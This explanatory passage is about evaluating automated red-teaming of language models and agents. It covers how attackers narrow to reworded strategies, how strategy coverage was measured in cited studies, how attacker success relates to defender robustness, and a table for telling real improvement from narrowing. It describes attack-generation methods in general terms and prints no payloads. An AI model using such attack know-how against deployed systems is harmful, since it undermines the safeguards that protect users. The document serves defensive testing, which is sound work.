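Whether an attacker seems to have narrowed depends on what the tester measures. In Tava's second study, a score based on shared three-word phrases stayed between 0.98 and 1.04 times its initial value while the spread in meaning fell by 30% to 48%, so a tester who compared only wording would have seen no loss of variety. Counting strategies can mislead too. In one of the earlier runs, the attacker came to use its strategies more evenly, but the attacks within each strategy became more alike.

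In *PIPETTE*, a study of attacks on AI agents that read untrusted data, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that attackers can satisfy a reward for varied text by rewording the same strategy. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly found that keeping the attacker's word choices more random did little to restore variety.

To measure strategies directly, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack worked. They reduced the descriptions to a small set of shared components and had a language model rate how fully those components explained attacks from another source. For one existing training method, the score levelled off at about 0.20 with one target model and 0.35 with another, even though the attacker kept succeeding. A method that rewarded new strategies reached about 0.60 and 0.77.

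They also compared two existing attack methods as sources of training data for defenders. One attacker succeeded at least once on 68.75% of its training tasks and the other on 33.39%. But the defender trained on the more successful attacker's output was less robust. The strongest of three unfamiliar attacks beat it on 47.5% of test tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other defender.

That is 19 of 40 tasks against 11. In three other comparisons, with a different defender or training method, the gap was only one or two tasks, and in one of them it was reversed. The results are good evidence that a more successful attacker doesn't guarantee a better defender, but weak evidence that it usually produces a worse one.

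### What a falling success rate means

When an attacker's success rate falls over several rounds of testing and repair, the system may have improved, or the attacker may have narrowed to attacks that the system has learned to resist. In experiments by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the attacker's reward fell during co-training as the defender learned. Training against the larger of two attackers cut the attack success rate by about three-quarters in one standard test, from 18.8% to 4.7%, but by only about two-fifths in a collection of attacks with a different style, from 39.3% to 24%. The researchers suggest that the narrow range of training attacks may explain the difference.

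A tester can distinguish between explanations for a fall in the attacker's success rate by keeping a copy of the original system and a varied archive of early attacks. Suppose the attacker and an independent set of attacks both succeeded 40% of the time at first, and the attacker's rate has since fallen to 10%.

| What happened | Current attacks on the original system | Archived attacks on the current system | Independent attacks on the current system |
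|---|---|---|---|
| The system improved broadly | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| The attacker became weaker | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| The system learned to resist a few strategies | 60% | 35% | 40% |

The last row is the easiest to mistake for progress, because the attacker is stronger than ever against the original system and the current system stops most of its attacks. Only the archived and independent attacks reveal the problem. Since the defender may have learned from the archive, the independent attacks need to come from people or methods that had no part in the training.

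The tester should also report diversity and success rates for each strategy. If the attacker has stopped using a strategy, the attacker's overall success rate doesn't show whether that strategy still works. The same checks apply to a driving planner. After each repair, the tester can rerun the old failures, simulate ordinary disturbances at random, and try a failure generator that had no role in the repairs.
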